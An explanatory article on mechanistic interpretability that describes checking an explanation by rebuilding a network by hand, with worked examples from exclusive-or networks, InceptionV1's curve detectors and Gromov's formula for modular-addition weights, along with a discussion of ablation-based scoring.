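# Rebuilding a neural network by hand from its mechanistic explanation

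## What rebuilding a network tests

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, and nobody can tell what the program does by glancing at them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs and how its weights carry out that algorithm. Researchers can get this wrong, and one way to check an explanation is to rebuild the network, or part of it, by hand. A researcher writes weights or ordinary computer code that follow from the explanation, without any training on the task, and compares the result with the original trained network. Researchers have done this for curve detectors in an image classifier, for small networks that do clock arithmetic, and for pieces of language models.

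### Units, layers and training

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*). The function's output is the unit's activation. A very common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers. Each layer takes its inputs from the layer before, and the last layer gives the network's answer. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers.

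Training starts from small random weights and a set of examples. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. For a language model, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times, and nothing in the procedure favours weights that a person could read.

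Rebuilding work often involves two special kinds of layer, convolutional layers and attention layers. A convolutional layer, common in image networks, slides a small grid of weights (5 by 5, say) across the image and calculates the same weighted sum at every position, so it can detect a pattern anywhere in the image. Attention layers are part of the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture for large language models. For each position in a text, an attention layer takes a weighted sum of the vectors (lists of numbers) at that position and the earlier ones. It calculates the weights anew for each text from how similar the positions are, using a measure of similarity learned in training. Each copy of this mechanism is called an attention head, and a layer usually has several.

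### What a mechanistic explanation claims

The idea that a person could read an algorithm off trained weights owes much to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examines an image classifier unit by unit and describes "circuits", small groups of units and the weights that connect them. The word "mechanistic" has since been applied to much other work, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of it. The narrowest, which is the one that matters for rebuilding, requires a causal account of how the values inside the network produce its output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides such an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the places in the network that carry out each step.

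A tiny example shows both. Exclusive-or is the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit that draws one straight line between its yes and no cases cannot compute it, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Two hidden units are enough. Jurafsky and Martin give these weights:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

If both inputs are 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. If only one input is 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 0, and the output is 1. The output unit also applies ReLU, which changes nothing on these inputs.

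Jurafsky and Martin chose these numbers, but suppose that training had produced them. A mechanistic explanation would be that h1 counts the ones, h2 is active only when both inputs are 1, and the output takes the count and cancels it when h2 is active. This explanation goes further than the truth table because it gives each hidden unit a role, and someone who looked inside the network could find that those roles were wrong.

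### The test, step by step

The rebuilding test then runs as follows.

1. State the explanation fully enough that someone who had never seen the weights could follow it.
2. Turn it into a specification: for each unit, which inputs it reads, what it calculates from them, and how strongly it acts on the next layer.
3. Write weights, or code, that meet the specification.
4. Run the original network and the rebuild on the same inputs.
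5. Compare them.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step, because explanations in prose leave things out. "Active only when both inputs are 1" does not determine the bias of h2 or its weight on the output. A bias of −1 with an output weight of −2 works. So does a bias of −1.5 with an output weight of −4, since h2 then reaches only 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and the output still falls by 2. Whoever rebuilds the network has to choose, and if they look up the learned values, part of any later agreement comes from copying and is not evidence for the explanation. Olah and colleagues describe their hand-set curve detectors as a "cleanroom reimplementation", a term from software engineering for rewriting a program without copying its code.

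A stand-alone rebuild runs as a separate network, and the researcher compares its behavior with the original's. This suits small networks with a complete explanation. For a large network, the explanation usually covers only a part, and the natural test is to replace that learned part with the handwritten one and leave everything else unchanged. The later layers developed around the learned part, including its quirks, so the loss goes up if the rebuild lacks something they depend on. But language models sometimes show the Hydra effect, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as compensation after an intervention. Other components make up for the disturbed one, so a poor replacement may raise the loss less than it otherwise would.

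"Compare" can also mean several things. An output match is agreement in the final answers. An activation match is agreement in the values of the internal units on each input. A weight match is agreement between the written and the learned weights, but many different sets of weights can represent the same network. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) mentions two changes that leave a network equivalent: reordering the units of a layer, and scaling up a unit's incoming weights while scaling down its outgoing weights to compensate. In the network above, h1 could have incoming weights of 2 and 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and every answer would stay the same. A fair comparison of weights first undoes such changes. An exact weight match then guarantees an activation match and an output match, but the reverse does not hold.

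### Scoring a substitution

Exact agreement is rare outside toy cases, so researchers need a score for partial success. The usual one compares three losses: that of the original network, that of the network with the rebuilt part in it, and that of the network after an ablation, which means removing the part, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. Recovered performance is then

(ablated loss − rebuilt loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

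Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0. Setting one attention head to zero raises the loss to 3.0, and putting a hand-written head in its place gives 2.2. The score is (3.0 − 2.2) / (3.0 − 2.0), or 80%. A perfect replacement would score 100%, and one no better than zeroing the head would score 0%.

The formula is standard in research on sparse autoencoders, which are trained networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers put an autoencoder's output into the original network the same way they would a rebuild's, although the autoencoder is produced by training rather than by hand. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the score under the name "loss recovered". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs the language model three times on the same 1,000 held-out text sequences: once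 unchanged, once with the activations at the chosen place set to zero, and once with those activations replaced by the reconstruction.

The problem is that the score depends on the ablated loss, which varies with the ablation method. In the earlier example, if the head's output were replaced with its average instead of with zero, this milder ablation might give a loss of 2.4. The same rebuild would then score (2.4 − 2.2) / (2.4 − 2.0), or 50%, although it still raises the model's loss by 0.2. If the ablated loss were 2.1, the score would be −100%, because the hand-written head would raise the loss more than a constant output does.

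Zero is a convenient baseline but has little else to recommend it. A unit whose activation stays near 5 whatever the input carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero may disrupt every later layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component and lists the alternatives in use. Mean ablation substitutes the average activation over some set of inputs, and resample ablation substitutes the activation from a different input. Other researchers add random noise to the input, or search for the constant that raises the loss least. Li and Janson introduced this last method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) and proved that it gives the smallest rise in loss of any ablation that cuts a component off completely from the input. They found that the rise under the older methods is typically much larger, and that the excess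 comes from feeding misleading values to the rest of the network. For any rebuild that falls short of the original, the optimal constant therefore gives the lowest score, and zero will often give an inflated one.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies that had tested parts of language models by ablation, and no two had used quite the same method. When they varied the method on known circuits, the faithfulness scores often changed a good deal. They concluded that a circuit's score depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the circuit.

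Even with a fixed baseline, a high percentage can hide a large drop in performance. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports an autoencoder that scored 98.2% against zero ablation when OpenAI's researchers put it into GPT-4. With the autoencoder in place, the model's loss was about what would be expected from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The remaining 1.8% was most of the improvement from the last nine-tenths of the training. A reader needs the three raw losses to see this, because the percentage alone doesn't show it.

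### Two mechanisms for one function

A perfect score would still leave a problem. Olah uses the fact that the absolute value of a number x equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When two inputs are each 0 or 1, exclusive-or is the absolute value of their difference, and this gives a second network with two hidden units:

g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

In this network, one unit is active when only the first input is 1, the other is active when only the second input is 1, and the output adds the two units. Neither unit counts how many inputs are 1 or cancels the other's contribution.

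| Inputs | h1, h2 | Output of the first network | g1, g2 | Output of the second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs on all four inputs in the task. Their hidden values differ, and no reordering or rescaling can make them match, because the first network has the same hidden state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second has a different one for each. The networks give opposite answers on the input in the last row, which is off-distribution, meaning that inputs of this kind were not used in training or in checking the rebuild.

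Suppose the second network is the original, and a researcher wrongly explains it as counting and cancelling. They write the first network as their rebuild and run both on all four inputs the task allows. The outputs match every time, even though the explanation is false. A match therefore shows only one way the original could work, which may not be how it does work.

Comparing activations as well as outputs helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Olah supports requiring activations to match with an analogy to sorting. Many algorithms sort a list, but if two must have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. However, Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations can fit the same activations. They trained a small network on exclusive-or, with two hidden layers of three units, and searched all its sub-networks. In this one trained network,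 85 sub-networks computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, they found about 536 ways per sub-network to interpret the units as logic gates consistently with their actual activations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports non-unique circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that uniqueness may not matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That seems fair for inputs like those already checked. It is weaker for a new kind of input, where two explanations that have made the same predictions so far may make different ones, as they do at (0.5, 0.5).

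### Rebuilding among other checks

Rebuilding is seldom the only evidence for an explanation. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments for curve detectors, including finding the images that most activate a unit, checking how later layers use it, and, last, setting the weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists handcrafted replacements among the ways to validate an explanation, along with predicting a component's activations, explaining a network's odd failures, and using the explanation for a practical purpose. The list also includes the reverse test, in which a researcher writes a network by hand, so that its mechanism is known for certain, and then checks whether an interpretability tool can find it.

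The method most similar to rebuilding is intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation inside the original network and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Intervention would have revealed the mistake made by the researcher above. If the original network counted and cancelled, setting its second hidden unit to zero would make only the answer for 1, 1 wrong. In the network that takes differences, the same intervention makes the answer for 0, 1 wrong instead.

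Interventions don't always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also tested two candidate algorithms on their exclusive-or network by setting internal values to what they would be for another input, and both algorithms passed perfectly. A very incomplete explanation can also pass an intervention test. Someone who knows only that h2 matters when both inputs are 1 can predict which answer will be wrong if h2 is removed. To rebuild the network, they would also need to know what h1 does and how much h2 has to correct it.

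## Curve detectors written from scratch

The first well-known rebuild reproduced the small part of an image classifier that detects curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied the learned weights to find out how the classifier builds its curve detectors. They then wrote a second network by hand that detects curves by the same method, and compared the two. They called the handwritten one an "artificial artificial neural network".

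### Ten units in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier with about 10,000 units. It was trained only to name what each photograph shows in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Although it was not explicitly trained to detect curves, it developed ten units in its fifth layer (called mixed3b) that respond to curves, each to curves facing a different direction.

Olah and colleagues report that these units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit's activation faded and the next one's rose. The curve's colour, brightness and texture made little difference, and this invariance later proved hard to reproduce by hand. Small lines sticking out at right angles from a curve, like the marks around a clock face, slightly raise the units'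 activation, and nobody has fully explained why.

Curves suited a first attempt because they are only slightly more complex than edges. Researchers already agreed that image networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that single units could represent anything more complicated. Curve detectors are also close enough to the pixels for a person to trace every connection back to the image, and they are easy to test because a computer can draw any number of curves.

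### From edges to curves

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the explanation in his Alignment Newsletter as a chain of four stages: Gabor filters, proto-lines, lines and early curves, and finally curves.

A Gabor filter is a small grid of weights with positive and negative stripes side by side. Its output is high where a bright strip lies next to a dark one at the filter's angle, as happens at an edge. In the first layer, these filters usually come in pairs, one the negative of the other. If one filter outputs x at some position before the ReLU, the other outputs −x. A second-layer unit that adds their activations therefore computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value from the exclusive-or example. The unit responds to an edge whichever side is dark.

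Each unit in the third layer takes its inputs from a 3 by 3 block of positions, so it can join edges end to end. Positive weights on the horizontal-edge units at the left, middle and right of the block make a detector for a short horizontal line, or proto-line. The fourth layer combines short lines in a row into a longer line, and short lines that each turn a little from the last into a small, early curve. The ten units in the fifth layer combine lines and early curves into full-sized curves.

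The same rule describes how each shape is built from the one before. Shah states it as positive weight along the tangent of the new shape. A tangent is the straight line that touches a curve at a point and runs in the curve's direction there. An arch's tangent slopes upward on the left, is level at the top and slopes downward on the right, so an arch detector needs positive weights on units that detect lines with these slopes at the corresponding positions. Suppose the detector covers five points along the arch, each matching line adds 1, and the bias is −3. A complete arch gives 5 − 3 = 2. A level straight line matches only at the top, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, and ReLU turns that into 0.

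Olah and colleagues found that early curve detectors facing the same way as the final curve have positive weights at every point along it, and those facing the opposite way have negative weights. The negative weights probably explain why the ten units in the fifth layer don't respond to curves facing the wrong way, while the early curve detectors in the fourth layer respond weakly to them. An upside-down arch strongly activates the early detectors for that shape, and they subtract more from the arch unit than the weak false response of the early arch detectors adds.

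The explanation simplifies the network. InceptionV1 carries out this last step with a small layer that compresses its inputs, followed by a 5 by 5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two layers together to get one readable grid, and they note that this leaves out a ReLU between them. They also describe many smaller connections whose role they did not understand.

### One pattern in many rotations

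Even with a single rule, a circuit with about 50,000 weights would be slow to check by hand. Symmetry makes it manageable. A detector for an arch and a detector for an arch lying on its side do the same job at different angles, and their weights are nearly the same pattern, rotated. The technical name for this property is equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, define it with the equation

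f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the image around some position, f(x) is the list of the ten curve units' activations there, and g is a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees. g rotates the image on the left side of the equation, and on the right side it moves each activation along the list by one place for every 36 degrees. If the equation holds, rotating the image by 36 degrees gives the same ten activations, each shifted to the next unit.

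Symmetry reduces the number of weights a person has to understand between one family of rotated units and the next. Suppose ten early curve units feed ten final ones through 5 by 5 grids of weights, making 100 grids and 2,500 weights. If only the angle between the two units matters, ten grids are enough, and the other 90 are rotated copies. An arch is also its own mirror image, so the grid for an early curve turned 36 degrees clockwise is the reflection of the grid for one turned 36 degrees anticlockwise. That leaves six different grids, so a person can understand all 2,500 weights by understanding 150.

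Shah estimates the reduction for the whole curve circuit at about 50-fold, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 1,000 weights to explain instead of 50,000. Convolution had already provided a similar reduction for position. Without it, each curve detector would have thousands of copies at different positions, and someone would have to find them all.

Olah and colleagues tested the idea of rotated families by training another network, loosely based on InceptionV1, and forcing half of its units to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. The researchers predicted that if curve detectors are naturally a rotated family, they should appear among these units, and the detectors did appear. The network's accuracy as a classifier was abysmal because the researchers had not tried to tune it, but the prediction concerned only which features would form.

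Nothing in InceptionV1 itself forces the copies to be exact. One unit may have slightly different connections from its neighbours, and some families have a gap where a rotated copy should be. The ten curve units are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps in the directions they cover. A few other units, which respond to curves in two quite different directions, partly fill these gaps. An explanation that treats the ten units as perfect copies is much shorter, but it leaves out their differences.

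### Filling in the weights

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk, Olah describes using a small Python program to fill in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers, ending in curve detectors. Cammarata later extended this network for the published article.

A short program can fill in so many weights because the rule and the symmetry together determine most of them. The formula below illustrates the idea and is not taken from Olah's code. Let a be the direction that an early curve unit responds to, and let t(p) be the direction in which the full-sized curve faces at point p. For points on the curve, set

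weight at p = k × cos(a − t(p))

where k is an overall strength, and set the weight to zero everywhere else. Take a curve that turns through 80 degrees from end to end, and let k be 1. At five evenly spaced points, the formula gives these weights:

| Early curve unit | −40° | −20° | 0° (middle) | 20° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the same way as the full curve | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
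| Turned by 30° | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Faces the opposite way | −0.77 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.77 |

The learned weights have all three of these patterns. Olah and colleagues saw positive weights along the whole curve for early curves facing the same way, and negative weights for those facing the opposite way. When the early curve was slightly rotated, the weights were often stronger on the side where the two curves lined up better. A loop over the ten directions would then produce every rotated copy without any new design decisions.

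According to Shah, Olah set the weights without looking at the original network. This rules out direct copying, but Olah did two jobs that a cleanroom rewrite in software engineering normally gives to separate groups. One group reads the original program and writes a specification, and the other writes new code from the specification alone. *Curve Circuits* credits Olah with the earliest understanding of how lines and edges build curves and with many of the first diagrams of the weights, and he had been studying InceptionV1's weights since 2018.

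Olah could hardly have remembered 50,000 numbers, but he could remember their pattern, which is the explanation the rebuild was meant to test. Familiarity could still have helped with choices the explanation leaves open, such as how strong to make the negative weights relative to the positive ones. The rebuild shows that the person who understood the circuit best could write it by hand. An attempt by a second person working only from a written account would have shown whether the account was complete enough to use.

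### Testing on drawn curves

The researchers drew artificial curves of varying radius and orientation and measured the activations of the learned and handwritten detectors. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handwritten units approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is an approximate activation match between a stand-alone rebuild and the original, measured at the last stage of the circuit.

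To match a learned unit even approximately, a handwritten unit has to respond to the correct direction, and its activation has to fall at about the right rate as the curve rotates. It also has to respond over a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter, as learned units do, because a tight curve turns through more directions than a gentle one of the same length. However, the learned units are less smooth than this description suggests. Changes in orientation or radius too small for a person to notice can move their activation by several standard deviations, and a few simple rules are unlikely to reproduce those jumps.

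The match shows that the explanation is sufficient for detecting drawn curves. If it had left out an essential stage, or had the sign of an important group of weights wrong, the error would have passed through the later layers and made the last units respond to the wrong shapes. Shah considers the result strong evidence that at least this author understood the detectors. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called being able to write the weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems".

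As with the two exclusive-or networks, the match does not establish which method the original uses. A program that compared each patch of the image with stored arcs could, with a little adjustment, respond to radius and orientation in much the same way. The evidence connecting Olah's version to InceptionV1 comes from the earlier inspection of the learned weights, where the tangent pattern is visible. The rebuild showed that this pattern is enough to detect curves, at least in drawings, which the inspection could not show.

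### Colour, texture and photographs

Curves are harder to detect in photographs, and Shah notes that the handwritten detectors, unlike the originals, were not robust to colours and textures. A curve in a photograph may be the outline of a brown dog on brown carpet, where the fur and carpet are full of short edges unrelated to it. Despite decades of work, detecting curves across ordinary photographs is arguably still unsolved with classical methods. InceptionV1's units are interesting because they do this fairly well, whereas the rebuild reproduced mainly the easier part of their job.

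Researchers already know some of what a fuller version would need. Olah and colleagues describe connections from units that detect a change of colour to units that detect lines. A line unit becomes more active if the colours on its two sides differ, whatever they are, and less active if the colour changes along its length. Line detectors also seem to receive weak negative input from parallel lines nearby, which would help distinguish a single line from a striped texture. The small weights that nobody had explained may also matter, because although each has little effect on a clean drawing, a photograph activates many more of the units they come from.

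Tests with drawn curves also can't show what else a unit responds to. In earlier work, the team had sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for one of the ten units, without seeing its activations, and then estimated how much each kind of image contributed to the unit's average output over ImageNet. Clear and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The rest came from images labelled as something else, mostly at low activations. The researchers suspected labelling mistakes and noise, and many of these images did contain faint curves that the labeller had missed. Whatever the cause, a good part of what later layers receive from this unit comes from images that look nothing like a clean arc on a plain background.

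One way to test the handwritten units on photographs is to put them into InceptionV1 and measure its performance. Nanda writes in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* that the team did this and compared performance, but he gives no figure. The network's performance can't be inferred from the result on drawn curves, because a unit can respond correctly to every arc and still pass misleading values to later layers when a photograph contains fur or grass.

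Nanda calls the curve work a gold standard for interpretability but warns that a number of its techniques will not work on other networks. One obstacle is size. Olah said in the 80,000 Hours interview in 2021 that the largest circuit anyone had understood this carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Another obstacle is that language has no obvious equivalent of rotating a picture by 36 degrees. Shah wondered whether equivariance was common in networks trained on realistic tasks or a special feature of vision. Without equivariance, someone explaining a circuit of the same size would have to account for all 50,000 weights instead of about 1,000.

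### Curve detectors spread across several units

The rebuild was also based on the assumption that the ten units were the right things to rebuild. Networks can store more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units, an arrangement called superposition. Someone who studies units one at a time can miss such a feature completely, even if later layers use it.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features of this kind. She trained them on activations from the first five layers, using five billion samples from ImageNet photographs. In the fifth layer, she focused on the branch with 5 by 5 convolutions, where earlier research had found most of the curve detectors, and gave the autoencoder's dictionary eight entries for every unit. She then tested the entries with drawn curves of different radii and orientations,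 as Cammarata's team had done with the units.

Some of the autoencoder's entries closely matched the known curve units. Others filled several gaps in the family by responding to curves in directions that no single unit covered. Gorton also examined one of the units that respond to curves in two directions. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three entries, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many entries at once. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double entry fell and those of the single-curve entries grew.

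Gorton describes the study as a very early report, and it relies on examples without measuring how common they are. The result also depends on the autoencoder's settings, as the double entry shows, so it does not give a definite number of missing detectors. But Gorton found the new entries with a different method, and they then behaved like curve detectors on the same drawings, so it is hard to dismiss all of them as accidents of training.

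The extra detectors mostly support the symmetry argument. The uneven spacing of the ten units looked like an exception to the pattern of rotated copies, and part of that unevenness disappears once the extra detectors are included. But they also show that the rebuild is incomplete, since ten handwritten units cannot supply everything the fifth layer represents about curves. Gorton studied what the new detectors respond to but did not trace the weights that build them, so the tangent rule may or may not describe them too. The double units are a harder case, because if one is really two curve detectors sharing a unit, a rebuild made only from rotated copies of a single curve would leave it out, and later layers that depend on it would receive the wrong values.

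## Modular addition with weights given by a formula

Modular addition has so few possible inputs that a researcher can check all of them. It also has an exact definition, whereas no formula defines a curve in a photograph, which is one reason the handwritten curve detectors could only approximate the learned ones. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for every weight of a small network that performs modular addition. Gromov also trained networks on the task and found that their weights had nearly the same form.

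### The task and the network

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and m + n mod p is the remainder after dividing m + n by p. For example, if p is 5, then 3 + 4 mod p is 2, the remainder after dividing 7 by 5.

Gromov's network receives each number as a list of p entries, with a 1 in the position for that number and 0 everywhere else, so nothing in the input shows that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Each hidden unit has one weight for every possible m and one for every possible n. It adds the two weights for the current m and n and squares the sum. The network uses squaring instead of ReLU because squaring makes the algebra exact. Each of the p output units then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units, and the network's answer is the number with the highest output.

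Many researchers had already studied this task because of a puzzle called grokking. A network trained on, say, half of the p² possible pairs soon gets all of those right but fails on the rest. Much later, it rather suddenly gets the held-out pairs right too. Knowing what the network has learned by then would help explain the delay.

### Why the formula works

Gromov's formula gives each hidden unit a frequency k and two phases, α and β. The unit's weights are then

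weight from m: cos(2πkm/p + α)

weight from n: cos(2πkn/p + β)

weight to output q: cos(2πkq/p + α + β)

The frequency is how many full waves the weights complete as the number runs from 0 to p − 1, and a phase shifts a wave sideways. The phase in the output layer must equal the sum of the two phases in the input layer.

Call the three angles in these lines u, v and w. The unit's activation is

(cos u + cos v)² = cos² u + cos² v + 2 cos u cos v

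Only the cross term, 2 cos u cos v, combines m with n. It equals cos(u + v) + cos(u − v), and u + v contains the sum m + n. The output weight multiplies this by cos w, and a standard identity gives

cos(u + v) cos w = ½ cos(2πk(m + n − q)/p) + ½ cos(u + v + w)

The first term on the right does not depend on the phases α and β, and it reaches its maximum of ½ when q is the correct answer.

Once the squares are multiplied out as well, the rest of the product consists of eight unwanted cosines, with phases α + β, α − β, β − α, 3α + β, α + 3β, 2α + 2β, 2α and −2β. Each still depends on α and β, so they roughly cancel across many units with the same frequency and different phases, while the wanted terms add up. Gromov draws the phases at random. The unwanted part then shrinks relative to the wanted part as the number of hidden units N grows. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) put the error at order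 1/√N in *To Grok or Not to Grok*.

Evenly spaced phases do better than random ones. If α and β each take the values 0°, 120° and 240°, there are nine units for each frequency. The cosines of three evenly spaced angles sum to zero, even if the phases are doubled, but not if they are tripled. In every unwanted term, at least one of the two phases has a multiplier that isn't a multiple of three, so all eight terms cancel exactly. The nine units together give 9 × ½ = 4.5 times the wanted cosine.

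One frequency is enough in principle, but for a large p it hardly separates the right answer from its neighbours. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer off by 1 gets 99.8% of the right answer's score. Adding frequencies widens the gap. If p is odd and k runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2, the cosines add up to (p − 1)/2 at the right answer, where each equals 1, and to −½ at any other answer.

### A worked example with 18 units

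With p = 5, m = 3 and n = 4, the right answer is 2. There are two frequencies, 1 and 2, with nine units for each. At frequency 1, each increase of 1 in a number turns the angle by 72°, so m contributes cos(216° + α) and n contributes cos(288° + β). The table shows, step by step, how these weights lead to the nine units' effect on output 2.

| α, β | Sum of the two input weights | Squared | Weight to output 2 | Contribution to output 2 |
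|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 0° | −0.500 | 0.250 | −0.809 | −0.202 |
| 0°, 120° | −0.140 | 0.020 | −0.105 | −0.002 |
| 0°, 240° | −1.787 | 3.194 | 0.914 | 2.918 |
| 120°, 0° | 1.223 | 1.495 | −0.105 | −0.156 |
| 120°, 120° | 1.583 | 2.505 | 0.914 | 2.288 |
| 120°, 240° | −0.065 | 0.004 | −0.809 | −0.003 |
| 240°, 0° | 0.204 | 0.042 | 0.914 | 0.038 |
| 240°, 120° | 0.565 | 0.319 | −0.809 | −0.258 |
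| 240°, 240° | −1.083 | 1.172 | −0.105 | −0.123 |

The contributions add up to 4.5, as the algebra requires, although six of the nine are negative. On its own, the first unit would give output 0 the highest value. Someone studying only that unit would have trouble seeing that it belongs to a network that adds correctly.

The same calculation for the other outputs and for frequency 2 gives these totals:

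| Output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −3.64 | 1.39 | 4.50 | 1.39 | −3.64 |
| Frequency 2 | 1.39 | −3.64 | 4.50 | −3.64 | 1.39 |
| Total | −2.25 | −2.25 | 9.00 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

Each frequency alone gives fairly high scores to two wrong answers, but these differ between the frequencies, so only the right answer, 2, scores well at both. Doshi's version of the formula also multiplies every weight by the cube root of 2/N, where N is the number of units. With 18 units, this divides each output by 9, giving 1 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. For p = 97, the same grid would need 432 units, and the wrong outputs would be about −0.01.

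### Comparison with trained networks

To find out whether training produces such weights, Gromov measured how periodic the learned weights were, using the inverse participation ratio. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. The ratio is calculated by squaring each frequency's share of the total power and adding the squares. It is 1 if all the power is at one frequency, 0.5 if two frequencies have half each, and 1/p if the power is spread evenly. Doshi and colleagues average this ratio over a unit's three lists of weights.

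The ratio is low for random starting weights. Gromov found that it rose from the start of training, and faster around the time the network began to get held-out pairs right. It levelled off somewhat below the formula's value, so the trained weights still contained some noise, which more data and longer training reduced.

A high ratio means that the weights form clean waves. A network with clean waves could still add wrongly, because the ratio doesn't measure whether the output phase is the sum of the input phases. Gromov checked this separately and found that, in the trained networks, the difference between the output phase and that sum clustered strongly around zero.

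The third comparison was accuracy, and the formula did worse, needing wider networks than training did to reach 100%. Gromov attributes this to the phases. His were random, whereas training can adjust them together for better cancellation. The nine-unit grid supports this explanation, since it keeps the formula and removes the error just by choosing the phases well. Gromov also put the formula weights into networks with ReLU and other activation functions. These networks still worked, but they needed more units, and he had no proof of why they worked.

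Doshi and colleagues trained networks of 500 units on addition modulo 97 after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularization, which discourages memorizing, the networks memorized the wrong answers and still added held-out pairs correctly. Their units fell into two groups, one with highly periodic weights and one with weakly periodic weights. When the researchers removed units starting with the least periodic, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. Removing the most periodic units first had the opposite effect. The units whose weights resemble the formula are therefore the ones that add, and a rebuild containing only those units would leave out the memorized answers.

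### What the formula leaves open

A network of this size has 145,500 weights. The formula reduces them to a frequency and two phases for each unit, or 1,500 numbers, plus an overall scale. This is a strong claim about the form of the weights, and the trained networks support it. But Gromov did not predict the 1,500 numbers for any particular trained network. His formula matches the weights of a family of networks, and the explanation does little to predict which member of the family training will produce.

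In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 23. The networks used the same weights for both numbers, so each unit had one input phase, and its output phase was twice that. Cosines fitted the learned weights almost perfectly. The units covered all 11 frequencies, their amplitudes were nearly equal, and within each frequency their phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, much as in the grid above. A unit's frequency depended on its random starting weights. In the researchers' analysis, several frequencies compete within each unit, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest.

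But amplitudes are not always equal, and they matter. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the training procedure for networks that added modulo 31. Every procedure that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm. For their standard procedure and a modified one, a fitted trigonometric function by itself got every held-out pair right. The standard procedure concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 first-layer units, while the modified one spread it over about 254. Nobody could have predicted from the formula alone that the spread-out networks would be more robust to losing units, or that the concentrated ones would later learn subtraction about twice as fast.

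### Multiplication and polynomials

Adapting the formula to a new task is a good test of whether it captures a method or just fits one case. Some changes are easy. To compute m² + n² mod p, Gromov replaced m and n in the input weights with their squares and got 100% accuracy.

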